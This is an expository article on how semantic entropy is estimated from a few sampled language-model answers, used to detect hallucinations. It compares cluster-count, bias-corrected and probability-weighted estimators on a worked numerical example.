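# Estimating semantic entropy from a few sampled answers: cluster counts, answer probabilities, missing-mass corrections and Bayesian estimates

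## What semantic entropy is and why it must be estimated

Semantic entropy measures how widely a language model's answers to one question spread over different meanings. If a model gives the same answer every time, in whatever words, its semantic entropy for that question is zero. If it names a different city each time someone asks for the capital of a country, its semantic entropy is high. Researchers use the measure mainly to detect hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. They can compute it without knowing the right answer.

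*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy and tested it on a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, refined the method and brought it to a wider audience. The *Nature* paper settled on ten sampled answers per question, which has remained the usual number.

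### From answers to meanings

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer, its sequence probability, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The entropy of the distribution over whole answers mixes uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording. If a model splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", only the wording is uncertain. Semantic entropy removes the uncertainty about wording in three steps.

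Farquhar and colleagues first sampled ten answers to each question from the model at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. Temperature controls how often the model picks tokens other than the most likely ones. The researchers also sampled one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt, which they marked right or wrong. They used the other ten only to measure the spread of answers.

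The next step groups the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. The word "Paris" entails nothing alone, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as the full sentence. A second model judges entailment. The 2023 paper used a small model trained for the purpose, and the main experiments of 2024 used GPT-3.5. The procedure compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing cluster and opens a new cluster when it finds no match. Kuhn and colleagues checked their judge against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it correct in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage.

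The last step computes the entropy of the distribution over meanings:

H = −Σ p(m) log p(m)

Here the sum runs over all meanings, and p(m) is the probability that the model's answer has the meaning m, which is the total probability of all the strings that express m. The surprise of a meaning is −log p(m). In natural logarithms, it is close to zero for a meaning that is almost certain and about 2.3 for one with probability 0.1. Entropy is the average surprise. With K possible meanings, it ranges from zero, when one meaning has all the probability, to log K, when all K are equally likely.

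Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with three answers of probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is instead "It's Paris", the first two have the same meaning, with a combined probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

The grouping can be wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues' model answered a question about the launch of a television service, some of its answers gave the year and others the exact date. The judge put them in separate clusters, so a correct answer received a high entropy score. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments*, treat the meanings as unobserved and work out how informative a judge's verdicts on pairs of answers must be for any method to recover the entropy from them. The estimators in common use take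 the clusters as given and differ only in how they estimate entropy from them.

### Why a spread of meanings is a warning

Farquhar and colleagues focus on one kind of hallucination they call confabulation, in which the answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. A model that has learned a fact puts nearly all its probability on one meaning, while a model that hasn't must still produce some string, so its probability is spread over the plausible candidates.

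In an early experiment, Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from their largest model and found more distinct meanings, on average, for the questions it got wrong. On TriviaQA, the averages were 3.89 for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. On CoQA, they were 1.77 and 1.27.

The usual score for a detector of this kind is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose two wrong answers score 1.4 and 0.3, and three right answers score 0, 0.3 and 0.9. The wrong answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues report average AUROCs over 30 combinations of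 model and task of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy over strings, and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true.

But spread is an imperfect sign of error. Some questions have many right answers, so a model can vary its answers without being wrong. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) assembled 131 such questions in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, one of which has 722 acceptable answers. A worse case for a detector is a model that has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, because its semantic entropy is then zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such errors.

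How often a model's sampled answers all agree when it hallucinates depends on the model and the task. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates on seven benchmarks, where the answers all fell into one cluster for 39% to 99% of hallucinated queries. For GPT-5.4, the entropy of the cluster counts scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on four of the seven benchmarks, about the level of guessing.

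Some of that failure probably comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues merged answers whose numerical representations were similar enough, which is a cruder test than two-way entailment. A score computed from the same similarities without forming clusters reached 0.750 on financial summaries and 0.774 on handwritten cheques, compared with 0.492 and 0.500 for the counted entropy. So the answers did differ on those tasks, but the threshold grouped them together. On SQuAD the ungrouped score reached only 0.549, and there the model seems to have repeated the same wrong answers. A better estimator cannot help in that case, because the true entropy is close to zero.

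### One quantity, many estimates

Semantic entropy H is a single number for a given model, question and set of sampling settings. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes it as "independent of the estimator used" and renames the existing formulas so that readers don't confuse them with the quantity itself.

Nobody can compute semantic entropy directly. The probability of a meaning is a sum over every string that expresses it, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 strings of length ten alone. A researcher has only a handful of sampled answers and, for some models, their sequence probabilities. The number of possible meanings is also unknown. Larger samples would help, but each answer requires a run of the model, and grouping ten answers can take as many as 45 pairwise comparisons. Ciosek and colleagues consider even ten answers too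 computationally demanding in many practical cases.

Every published formula for semantic entropy therefore gives an estimate, and several of these formulas often share the name. The 2023 paper averaged −log p over the observed clusters, weighting each equally; the 2024 paper replaced this with two other formulas. Two 2026 benchmarks of hallucination detectors, *HalluScan* and *OpenHalDet*, both include a method called semantic entropy, but *HalluScan* computes it from the share of answers in each cluster and *OpenHalDet* from weights based on the answers' probabilities. The two methods can give different scores to the same ten answers, so a result for "semantic entropy" is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

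### A worked example

A small invented example shows the differences. Suppose a model's answers to a question can have six meanings, A to F, and someone samples ten answers. The sample contains six distinct strings, labelled with lowercase letters.

| Meaning | True probability | −p log p | Strings drawn | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.347 | a1 (probability 0.30) four times, a2 (0.10) twice | 6 |
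| B | 0.20 | 0.322 | b1 (0.08) once, b2 (0.04) once | 2 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.230 | c1 (0.06) once | 1 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.230 | d1 (0.03) once | 1 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.150 | none | 0 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.150 | none | 0 |

The third column adds up to the true semantic entropy, 1.429. A model choosing evenly among about four meanings would be equally uncertain, since e^1.429 is roughly 4.2. The calculation does not depend on which of the six meanings is correct.

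Someone who has only the sample does not know the second and third columns, or that E and F exist. If the model's interface returns only text, they also lack the string probabilities and have only the counts. Even the string probabilities can understate the probability of a meaning. Together, a1 and a2 have probability 0.40, while the meaning A has 0.50, because the model could also have phrased A in ways that were not sampled. This sample is not unusual, since ten draws from this distribution miss at least one of E and F about 85% of the time. Such omissions are the main reason small samples tend to understate entropy.

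### Judging an estimate

Suppose we draw many sets of ten answers from the same model and compute an estimate from each set. The bias of the estimator is the average of these estimates minus the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, so it measures how much the result depends on which answers happen to be drawn. The mean squared error is the average squared distance of the estimates from the true value, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

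Suppose three samples gave estimates of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for the question above, and treat these as all the repetitions. Their average is 1.2, so the bias is −0.229. The variance is 0.027, and the mean squared error is 0.052 + 0.027 = 0.079.

Bias and variance tend to trade off against each other. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, note that no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general. In their simulations, which drew samples of ten from 72 known distributions, the estimators with the least bias tended to have the most variance when the categories outnumbered the samples. For a real model and question the true entropy is unknown, so McCabe and colleagues measure error against an estimate from 100 answers instead.

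Reducing an estimator's mean squared error can leave its AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order in which a score ranks the answers. For example, an estimator that always returned half the true entropy would have a large bias but the same AUROC as the true entropy. A more accurate estimate helps detect more wrong answers only if it also changes the ranking, and whether it does must be tested experimentally.

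Researchers have proposed four ways to estimate semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues' discrete estimator calculates each cluster's share of the sampled answers and takes the entropy of those shares. Their main estimator weights each cluster by the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. McCabe and colleagues start from the cluster counts and correct them for meanings missing from the sample. Ciosek and colleagues start with a belief about the whole distribution over meanings, update it on the sampled answers, and report the average entropy under the updated belief.

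## Counting clusters: the discrete estimator and its bias

The discrete estimator needs only the number of sampled answers in each cluster. If n answers fall into k clusters with counts n₁ to n_k, the estimate is

Ĥ = −Σ (nᵢ/n) log(nᵢ/n)

Statisticians call this the plug-in estimator because it replaces the true probabilities in the definition of entropy with observed shares. In the worked example, the ten answers fell into clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the estimate is 0.3065 + 0.3219 + 0.2303 + 0.2303 = 1.089. The true semantic entropy is 1.429, so the estimate is 0.340 too low.

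### The case for counting

Counting works with any model that returns text, including commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. Once the answers are in clusters, the formula needs no prior belief, smoothing constant or guess about how many meanings exist, so the same clusters always give the same estimate.

Each answer is an independent draw from the model, so a cluster's share is on average exactly the probability of its meaning, however many ways the model could phrase that meaning. As the sample grows, each share converges to the true probability and the entropy of the shares converges to the true entropy, a property statisticians call consistency.

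Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, points out that if the number of categories stays fixed while the sample grows, the plug-in estimator is asymptotically minimax, meaning that no other estimator has a smaller worst-case error in the limit. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, cite similar results on its efficiency in large samples but warn of severe bias when many categories remain unseen. Ten answers are not a large sample, so most of what follows concerns how the estimator behaves in small samples.

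### Why the estimate is low on average

This happens because the function that turns a probability into its contribution to the entropy, f(x) = −x log x, is concave, meaning that its curve bends downwards everywhere. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's values is at most the function's value at the average.

Meaning E has probability 0.05 and contributes 0.150 to the true entropy. In ten answers, E does not appear about 60% of the time, and its estimated contribution is then zero. It appears once about 31.5% of the time, with a share of 0.1 and a contribution of 0.230, and twice about 7.5% of the time, with a contribution of 0.322. Its average share is exactly 0.05, but its average contribution is only 0.101. Samples that over-represent E do not make up for those that miss it, because the curve flattens as the share grows.

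Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) give the general proof in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*. The average estimate is the sum of the average contributions. By Jensen's inequality, each average contribution is at most f of the average share. The average share is the true probability, so the average estimate is at most the true entropy. Paninski adds that the two are equal only when one meaning has all the probability.

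The average can also be calculated exactly for any known distribution. A meaning with probability p appears j times in n answers with the binomial probability C(n, j) pʲ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. Multiplying each of these probabilities by f(j/n) and adding over every j and every meaning gives the expected estimate. For ten answers in the worked example, the results are:

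| Meaning | True probability | True contribution | Average estimated contribution | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.347 | 0.320 | 0.027 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.322 | 0.275 | 0.047 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.230 | 0.177 | 0.053 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.230 | 0.177 | 0.053 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.101 | 0.049 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.101 | 0.049 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.429 | 1.151 | 0.278 |

Over many samples of ten answers, the discrete estimate averages 1.151, a bias of −0.278. The four rarest meanings have a combined probability of 30% and cause almost three-quarters of the shortfall.

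The loss is even more concentrated in the example's sample. B, C and D appeared in exactly their true proportions, so they contribute no error. The excess of A (0.6 instead of 0.5) lowers the estimate by 0.040, and the absence of E and F lowers it by 0.300. E and F together have a tenth of the probability but account for 88% of the error.

Bastos and Montalvão (2025), in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*, found the same pattern at a larger scale. They generated a distribution over 1,000 outcomes with an entropy of 4.372 and drew 1,000 samples from it. Only 141 outcomes appeared. The other 859 had a combined probability of just 0.047, yet they caused most of the underestimate. They attribute this to the slope of −x log x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Small errors in the probabilities of rare outcomes therefore affect the entropy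 estimate disproportionately, and these are the main errors in a sample.

### How large the bias is

A simple approximation shows what the bias depends on. Near a probability p, the curve f bends with second derivative −1/p. The share of a meaning varies around p with variance p(1−p)/n. The average loss from curvature is half the product of the two, without the sign, which is (1−p)/2n. Adding this up over K meanings, whose probabilities sum to one, gives

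bias ≈ −(K−1)/2n

To this first approximation, the bias depends only on the number of meanings the model can produce and the sample size, not on the probabilities of the meanings. The worked example has six meanings, so the formula gives a bias of −0.25 for ten answers, while the exact value is −0.278.

The estimate also varies from one sample to the next. Paninski shows that for large samples its variance is approximately Var(log p)/n, where Var(log p) is the variance of the surprise across the model's answers. In the example the surprise ranges from 0.69 for A to 3.00 for E and F, and its variance is 0.675. For ten answers, that makes a standard deviation of about 0.26. The formula is only a rough guide at this size, but it is good enough to compare the spread with the bias:

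| Answers | First-order bias | Exact bias | Average estimate | Approximate standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.500 | −0.499 | 0.930 | 0.37 |
| 10 | −0.250 | −0.278 | 1.151 | 0.26 |
| 20 | −0.125 | −0.142 | 1.287 | 0.18 |

The near-perfect agreement at five answers is a coincidence. Paninski proves that the bias always shrinks as the sample grows and that its size never exceeds log(1 + (K−1)/n), which is 0.405 for ten answers (n = 10) and six meanings (K = 6).

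With ten answers, squared bias and variance contribute about equally to the mean squared error in this example (0.077 and 0.068). Doubling the sample roughly halves the variance but cuts the squared bias to about a quarter, so with twenty answers most of the error comes from chance. Bias makes up more of the error when the model can produce more meanings. Suppose a model chooses evenly among 100 meanings. The true entropy is 4.605, but 63% of samples of ten will contain ten different meanings and give exactly 2.303, and the rest will give a little less. Someone who repeated the experiment would see almost no variation and might conclude that the estimate was accurate. Paninski warns against this mistake in neuroscience, where researchers had drawn error bars from the spread of their samples alone, which could make the bars far too small to include the true value.

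The first-order formula is inaccurate when some meanings are very rare. A meaning with probability 0.001 contributes only 0.007 to the true entropy, so its absence from the sample can't lower the estimate by more than that. But for a sample of ten, the formula attributes a loss of almost 0.05 to it.

Because the bias differs between questions, it can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two meanings for one question, and for another puts 0.85 on one meaning and 0.005 on each of thirty others. The true entropies are 0.693 and 0.933, so the model is more uncertain about the second question. But in samples of ten, the discrete estimate averages 0.640 for the first and about 0.47 for the second. Most of the thirty rare meanings don't appear in the sample, so the second question looks less uncertain. This example is extreme, and experiments would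 be needed to find out how often real questions behave this way.

### Adding the bias back

The Miller–Madow correction, which dates from the 1950s, adds (K−1)/2n to the estimate to offset the bias of about −(K−1)/2n. K is unknown in practice, so people usually substitute the number of clusters in the sample. The sample in the example has four clusters, so the correction is 3/20 = 0.15 and the estimate rises from 1.089 to 1.239. With the true K of six, it would have risen to 1.339.

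Samples of ten from this distribution contain 4.0 of the six meanings on average. The corrected estimate therefore averages 1.300, with a bias of −0.128, less than half the size of the original. That is a considerable improvement for a one-line calculation that still needs only the counts. However, the correction helps least when the bias is largest. If all ten answers differ, it adds 0.45 to an estimate of 2.303, whether the model has twenty possible meanings or twenty thousand. Paninski shows that the correction can recover only about half a unit of entropy (in natural logarithms) when the categories greatly outnumber the samples.

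The jackknife, another general-purpose correction, estimates how fast the figure is still rising with sample size and extrapolates. In the example, leaving out each of the ten answers in turn gives ten estimates that average 1.060. The full sample gives 1.089, so the tenth answer added 0.029. If the bias is proportional to 1/n, the remaining bias is nine times that difference, or 0.263, and the jackknife estimate is 1.352. This is the closest of the three estimates to the true value of 1.429, though one sample is weak evidence about an estimator. In the extreme case described above, the jackknife recovers about twice as much of the gap as Miller–Madow but still leaves most of it.

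### What small counts cannot express

The largest value the discrete estimator can return is log n, which it reaches when every answer has a different meaning. This maximum is 1.609 for five answers, 2.303 for ten and 2.996 for twenty. One of the questions that McCabe and colleagues collected has 722 acceptable answers. If a model spread its answers evenly over 722 meanings, its semantic entropy would be 6.58, but the estimate from ten answers could be at most about a third of that. Any two questions whose ten sampled answers all differ in meaning get the same score, even if one has a dozen possible meanings and the other has thousands.

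Small samples also limit how finely the score can distinguish between questions. Only the sizes of the clusters matter, and five answers can split into clusters in just seven ways:

| Cluster sizes | Discrete estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.500 |
| 3, 2 | 0.673 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.950 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.055 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.332 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.609 |

Every question's score must be one of these seven values, so in a large test many scores tie, and a tie counts the same as a guess in the AUROC. There are also only six useful thresholds for flagging questions. Miller–Madow and the jackknife don't help, because they use the same cluster sizes, so questions with the same sizes still get the same score. Ten answers allow 42 splits but only 39 different values, because three pairs of splits have the same entropy. One of these pairs includes the worked example, since clusters of 6, 2,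 1 and 1 and clusters of 4, 3 and 3 both give 1.089.

Most ties are likely to be at zero, where all the sampled answers agree. If a model gives one meaning with probability 0.9, five answers will all have that meaning 59% of the time, and ten answers will do so 35% of the time. In those cases the score is zero, the same as for a model whose answers never vary in meaning.

Ten identical answers show, at 95% confidence, only that all other meanings have a total probability below about 26%. If that total is q, the chance of missing all of them in ten draws is (1−q)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when q is 0.259. The limit is 45% for five identical answers and 14% for twenty.

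If the hidden 26% all belongs to one other meaning, the true entropy is 0.57, and if ten other meanings share it equally, it is 1.17. The discrete, Miller–Madow and jackknife estimates are zero in both cases, because there is only one cluster and leaving out an answer changes nothing. A zero from ten answers is stronger evidence of confidence than a zero from five, but neither shows that the model would always give answers with the same meaning.

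### Why no estimator can be unbiased

Paninski gives a short proof that, for any fixed number of samples, no formula can remove the bias entirely.

An estimator assigns a number to every possible sequence of n answers. Its average is the sum, over all sequences, of that number multiplied by the sequence's probability. Because the draws are independent, each sequence's probability is a product of n of the probabilities p(m), so the average is a polynomial in those probabilities with degree at most n. Entropy contains their logarithms and is not a polynomial, so no estimator's average can equal the entropy for every distribution.

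This happens even with two answers and two possible meanings. Suppose the meanings have probabilities p and 1−p. If the estimator treats the two meanings alike, it can return only two values, one when the answers agree and one when they differ. The first must be zero, or the estimator would be wrong for a model that always gives the same answer. Call the second b. The answers differ with probability 2p(1−p), so the average estimate is 2bp(1−p). To match the true entropy of 0.693 at p = 0.5, b must be 1.386. But at p = 0.1 the average is then 0.250, while the true entropy is 0.325. Changing b to correct the estimate at p = 0.1 would make it wrong at p = 0.5. With more answers, the average estimate can be a polynomial of higher degree, which can follow the entropy more closely. It still can't match the entropy exactly, because the entropy curve is infinitely steep at zero and no polynomial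 is.

Paninski shows that an estimator restricted to the possible range, from zero to log K, must ignore the data if it is never to underestimate on average, even if it is allowed to overestimate. If all K meanings are equally likely, the true entropy is log K, the top of the range, so the estimator can average log K only by returning log K for every sample that could occur. Every sample could occur when all the meanings are possible, so the estimator must always return log K.

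The proof depends on fixing the sample size in advance, because this limits the degree of the polynomial. McCabe and colleagues mention an unbiased estimator by Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann, but they consider it incompatible with the possibility that the sample missed some meanings, which is the case that matters for language models.

### Choosing by error instead

Since some bias is inevitable, statisticians compare estimators by their mean squared error on distributions with a known entropy. Arora and colleagues did this for samples as small as ten. They generated 1,000 random distributions for each of several numbers of categories, from 2 to 1,000, and recorded which estimator had the smallest error. With ten samples, a Bayesian estimator was best for two categories, Miller–Madow for five, the jackknife for ten, and an estimator that adjusts the counts for unseen categories was best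 for 100 and 1,000. The discrete estimator had the smallest mean squared error only with 10,000 samples and ten categories, where all the estimators had nearly converged.

These distributions are synthetic, and a language model's meanings may not follow the same pattern. But the ranking agrees with the theory above. A fixed correction of a few tenths is about right when there are as many samples as categories, and far too small when there are a hundred times fewer samples.

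Bastos and Montalvão reached a similar conclusion with 1,000 categories and samples of 100 to 5,000. When there were fewer samples than categories, Miller–Madow and the discrete estimator both had much larger errors than three methods that allow for unseen outcomes. The differences shrank as the sample size grew. Their smallest sample was ten times the usual size for semantic entropy, so the result carries over only if the ratio of samples to categories determines the errors.

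Arora and colleagues' linguistic data show how the bias can change a scientific conclusion. They repeated an earlier analysis of whether the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns is related to the adjectives used with them. The strength of the relation is a difference between two entropies, and the earlier analysis had used the discrete estimator for both. The two biases do not cancel, because the entropies have different numbers of categories. For Italian, the relation measured 20.0% of its possible maximum with the discrete estimator and 11.4% with a Bayesian one. The relation remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages, but it was much weaker than it had seemed.

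Paninski also built an estimator by choosing the polynomial that minimises a bound on the worst-case error. He tested it with 50 samples and 200 categories, on distributions in which one category's probability varies and the others share the rest equally. Its largest error was about half the jackknife's and a fifth of the discrete estimator's. The method requires the number of categories as an input. For spike trains in neuroscience, that number follows from how the researcher divides up the recording, but for a language model's answers it is the semantic alphabet size, which has to be estimated from the same ten answers.

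## Weighting clusters by the probability of their answers

The discrete estimator and its corrections use only the sizes of the clusters. When a model's interface returns token probabilities, a researcher can also compute the exact probability of every sampled answer. The likelihood-weighted estimator uses these probabilities to weight the clusters. Several versions of it are in use under the same name, and for the ten answers in the worked example, the main ones give estimates from 0.51 to 2.34, compared with a true value of 1.429.

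### What counting throws away

Ten sampled answers give only a rough estimate of a string's probability. If a string has probability 0.30, its share of ten answers has a standard error of 0.145, so shares of 0.2 and 0.4 are both common. When token probabilities are available, multiplying them gives the exact value of 0.30 after the string is drawn once.

When two sampled answers differ in meaning, the discrete estimate is always 0.693. If the model gave one answer probability 0.9 and the other 0.001, weighting by those probabilities gives 0.009 instead. Weighting also breaks most of the ties that counting produces, because clusters of three and two answers no longer always score 0.673.

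For a model with only two possible answers, of probability 0.9 and 0.1, weighting lowers the mean squared error of the entropy estimate from 0.049 to 0.037 with ten samples, but it increases the bias. The true entropy is 0.325, while the weighted estimate averages 0.212 and the discrete one 0.267. Both answers appear in about 65% of samples of ten, and the weighted estimate is then exactly right. In the other 35% it is zero. The discrete estimate is exactly right only when the answers split nine to one, which happens 39% of the time. It is too high when the rare answer appears two or three times, and these overestimates partly offset the zeros. Weighting removes the overestimates but not the zeros, so its average is lower.

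Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, found the same pattern in a simulation with four strings of probability 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45, grouped into two meanings. Over 200 runs for each sample size, weighting gave more bias than counting in small samples, but its variance fell much faster as the sample grew. Both examples make the method look better than it is, because a few draws soon cover every string, while a language model can phrase most answers in far more than two ways.

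### Adding up distinct strings

The most defensible version takes each distinct string in the sample once. It adds up the probabilities of the strings in each cluster, then divides by the total so that the weights sum to one:

q(m) = Σ p(s), over the distinct sampled strings s with meaning m

w(m) = q(m) / Σ q

The estimate is the entropy of the weights w. In the worked example, A has the strings a1 and a2, so q(A) = 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The other sums are 0.12 for B, 0.06 for C and 0.03 for D, and the total is 0.61. Dividing each sum by the total gives weights of 0.656, 0.197, 0.098 and 0.049, and their entropy is 0.973.

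That is further from the true entropy than the discrete estimate of 1.089. Counting gets B, C and D exactly right in this sample, but weighting gets D wrong because the one string drawn for D has probability 0.03, while D as a whole has probability 0.10. Both methods miss E and F.

The distinct-string estimate converges to the true entropy, because as the sample grows, every string eventually turns up, each q(m) rises to p(m), and the total rises to one. But it may converge slowly. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two meanings, one with a single wording of probability 0.5 and the other with 500 wordings of probability 0.001 each. A typical sample of ten has five answers of each kind. Counting gives an entropy of 0.693, which is correct. The distinct-string sums are 0.5 and 0.005, which give an estimate of 0.056. The second meaning's sum would come near 0.5 only after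 thousands of draws. Weighting by string probabilities thus gives too much weight to meanings that the model can express in few ways, and it works worst when answers are full sentences.

Dividing by the total also discards how much of the model's probability the sample covers. The example's strings cover 0.61 of it. If every string had been a hundred times less probable, they would have covered only 0.0061, but the weights and the estimate would have been the same.

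### Adding every sampled copy

Code that loops over the ten answers can easily add the same answer's probability to its cluster more than once. Cluster A's sum is then 4 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.10 = 1.40, while the other sums stay at 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03. After rescaling, A has a weight of 0.870 and the entropy is 0.512, about a third of the true value.

A larger sample does not cure this. In n answers, a string with probability p appears about np times, and each appearance adds p, so the string contributes about np². Dividing by the total removes n, and the weight of a meaning converges to

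Σ p(s)², over all strings with that meaning, divided by Σ p(s)² over all strings

This limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the average of p(s) over the draws that land in a cluster tends to the sum of p(s) × p(s). Frequent strings are counted twice, since they are drawn more often and each draw adds a higher probability.

Suppose a model's answers have two meanings, each with probability 0.5, so the true semantic entropy is 0.693. The model always words the first meaning the same way but has five wordings for the second, each with probability 0.1. The squared answer probabilities sum to 0.25 for the first meaning and 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 for the second, so the weights converge to 5/6 and 1/6 and the estimate to 0.451. If the second meaning has 50 wordings, each with probability 0.01, the estimate converges to 0.097. Semantic entropy is supposed to ignore wording, but this estimate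 depends on the number of wordings even with unlimited samples.

### Whether the name Rao–Blackwellized fits

Researchers often call the weighted estimator Rao–Blackwellized, after a theorem about reducing variance. Under the theorem, replacing any estimate with its average over all the samples that share some feature with the one drawn leaves the expected value unchanged and never increases the variance.

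A cluster's share of the answers is an unbiased estimate of its probability, so a Rao–Blackwellized share would also be unbiased, but the weighted version is biased. In the model with two answers of probability 0.9 and 0.1, the rarer answer's weight is 0.1 when both answers appear and zero when only the common one does, so it averages 0.065. The variance falls in this example, but not because of the Rao–Blackwell theorem. McCabe and colleagues put the name in quotation marks and add "so-called".

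The model's probabilities can replace counts when one token settles the meaning. In the sotorasib example, the answers KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D differ only in the last letter. Someone could cut off each of the ten sampled answers just before that letter and average the model's probabilities for C and D over the answers. These averages have the same expected values as the counted shares and vary less. Most free-form answers have no single deciding token, so the method is hard to apply to them.

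### Length normalisation

A string's probability shrinks with every token. Ten tokens of probability 0.9 have a product of 0.35, and thirty have a product of 0.04. Length normalisation replaces the product by its geometric mean,

exp((1/T) Σ log p(token)),

where T is the number of tokens. Both strings then score 0.9.

The longer string's lower probability is correct, since the model is less likely to produce it. The reason to normalise is that each sampled string represents a whole meaning. A long answer usually has many more unsampled wordings than a short one, so its probability falls further below the probability of its meaning. Normalising compensates for this only roughly, and the resulting scores are no longer probabilities. Ciosek and colleagues call the replacement a heuristic.

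If each answer in the worked example has five tokens, the scores are the fifth roots of the string probabilities: 0.786 for a1, 0.631 for a2, 0.603 and 0.525 for b1 and b2, 0.570 for c1, and 0.496 for d1. Summing over every copy gives the clusters 4.406, 1.129, 0.570 and 0.496, and the entropy of the rescaled weights is 0.978. Counting each distinct string once gives an entropy of 1.295. The higher figure is closer to the true entropy, but this is because the scores are so similar that the weights mostly reflect how many different strings each cluster has.

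When every copy of a repeated answer is counted, flattening the probabilities improves the estimate. The weight of a meaning converges to its true probability multiplied by the average score of its answers, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. This is the cluster's share of the answers, tilted mildly towards meanings the model words confidently. In the example of one wording against five, again with five tokens per answer, the entropy estimate converges to 0.680. The true value is 0.693, and raw probabilities give 0.451. As the scores become more alike, the estimate approaches the discrete one.

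The flattening is strong in an example from Aichberger and colleagues, who list answers to the question of when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. A full sentence giving July 4 has a normalised score of 0.793, and the same sentence with September 17 has 0.517. If each sentence has about fifteen tokens, the first is some 600 times more probable than the second, but its score is only about 1.5 times as high. Wording also changes the scores as much as meaning does. The bare reply "July 4, 1776." scores 0.665, while a longer sentence with the same date scores 0.544, below the 0.623 of a sentence that gives July 2.

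Ciosek and colleagues compared the rescaled estimator with and without length normalisation on three models and four question sets, and consider it difficult to say which version is better. With two answers per question, the version without normalisation had the higher AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations. With five answers, the normalised version was ahead in 11. Many of these differences are within the margins of error. With five answers, the normalised version's AUROC was also within 0.012 of the discrete estimator's in every combination. This would be expected if the shares were only mildly tilted, and is harder to explain if a repeated string entered the sum only once.

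### The averaged logarithm

Aichberger and colleagues read the code behind Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 paper and found a different formula. It adds up string probabilities within each cluster, does not rescale them, and averages the logarithms over the M observed clusters:

−(1/M) Σ log q(m)

If we sum probabilities over the distinct strings in each cluster, the four clusters of the worked example have surprises of 0.916, 2.120, 2.813 and 3.507, which average 2.339. The entropy of six meanings cannot exceed log 6, or 1.792. The formula overestimates the entropy because it gives D, with a summed probability of 0.03, the same weight as A, with 0.40, while entropy weights each surprise by its probability.

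As the number of answers grows, the formula converges to the unweighted average of the true surprises, which is 2.150 for the worked example. By Jensen's inequality, that average is at least log K for K meanings, with equality only if all the meanings are equally likely. The limit therefore rises as the model puts more of its probability on one meaning. For two meanings with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is 2.308, although the true entropy is 0.056. For an even split, the limit is 0.693. With only ten answers the error is usually smaller, because the rare meaning is absent from about 90% of samples, which then score 0.01. In the other 10%, the nearly certain model scores higher than the evenly split one.

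The code averages over the four clusters when it should average over the ten answers. Aichberger and colleagues object that its average would be valid only if the clusters had been sampled from their own distribution, which they consider impossible to do directly. But anyone who samples an answer and notes its cluster has sampled a cluster with exactly the right probability. With the true cluster probabilities, the average surprise of the ten answers is 1.198, and such averages are unbiased.

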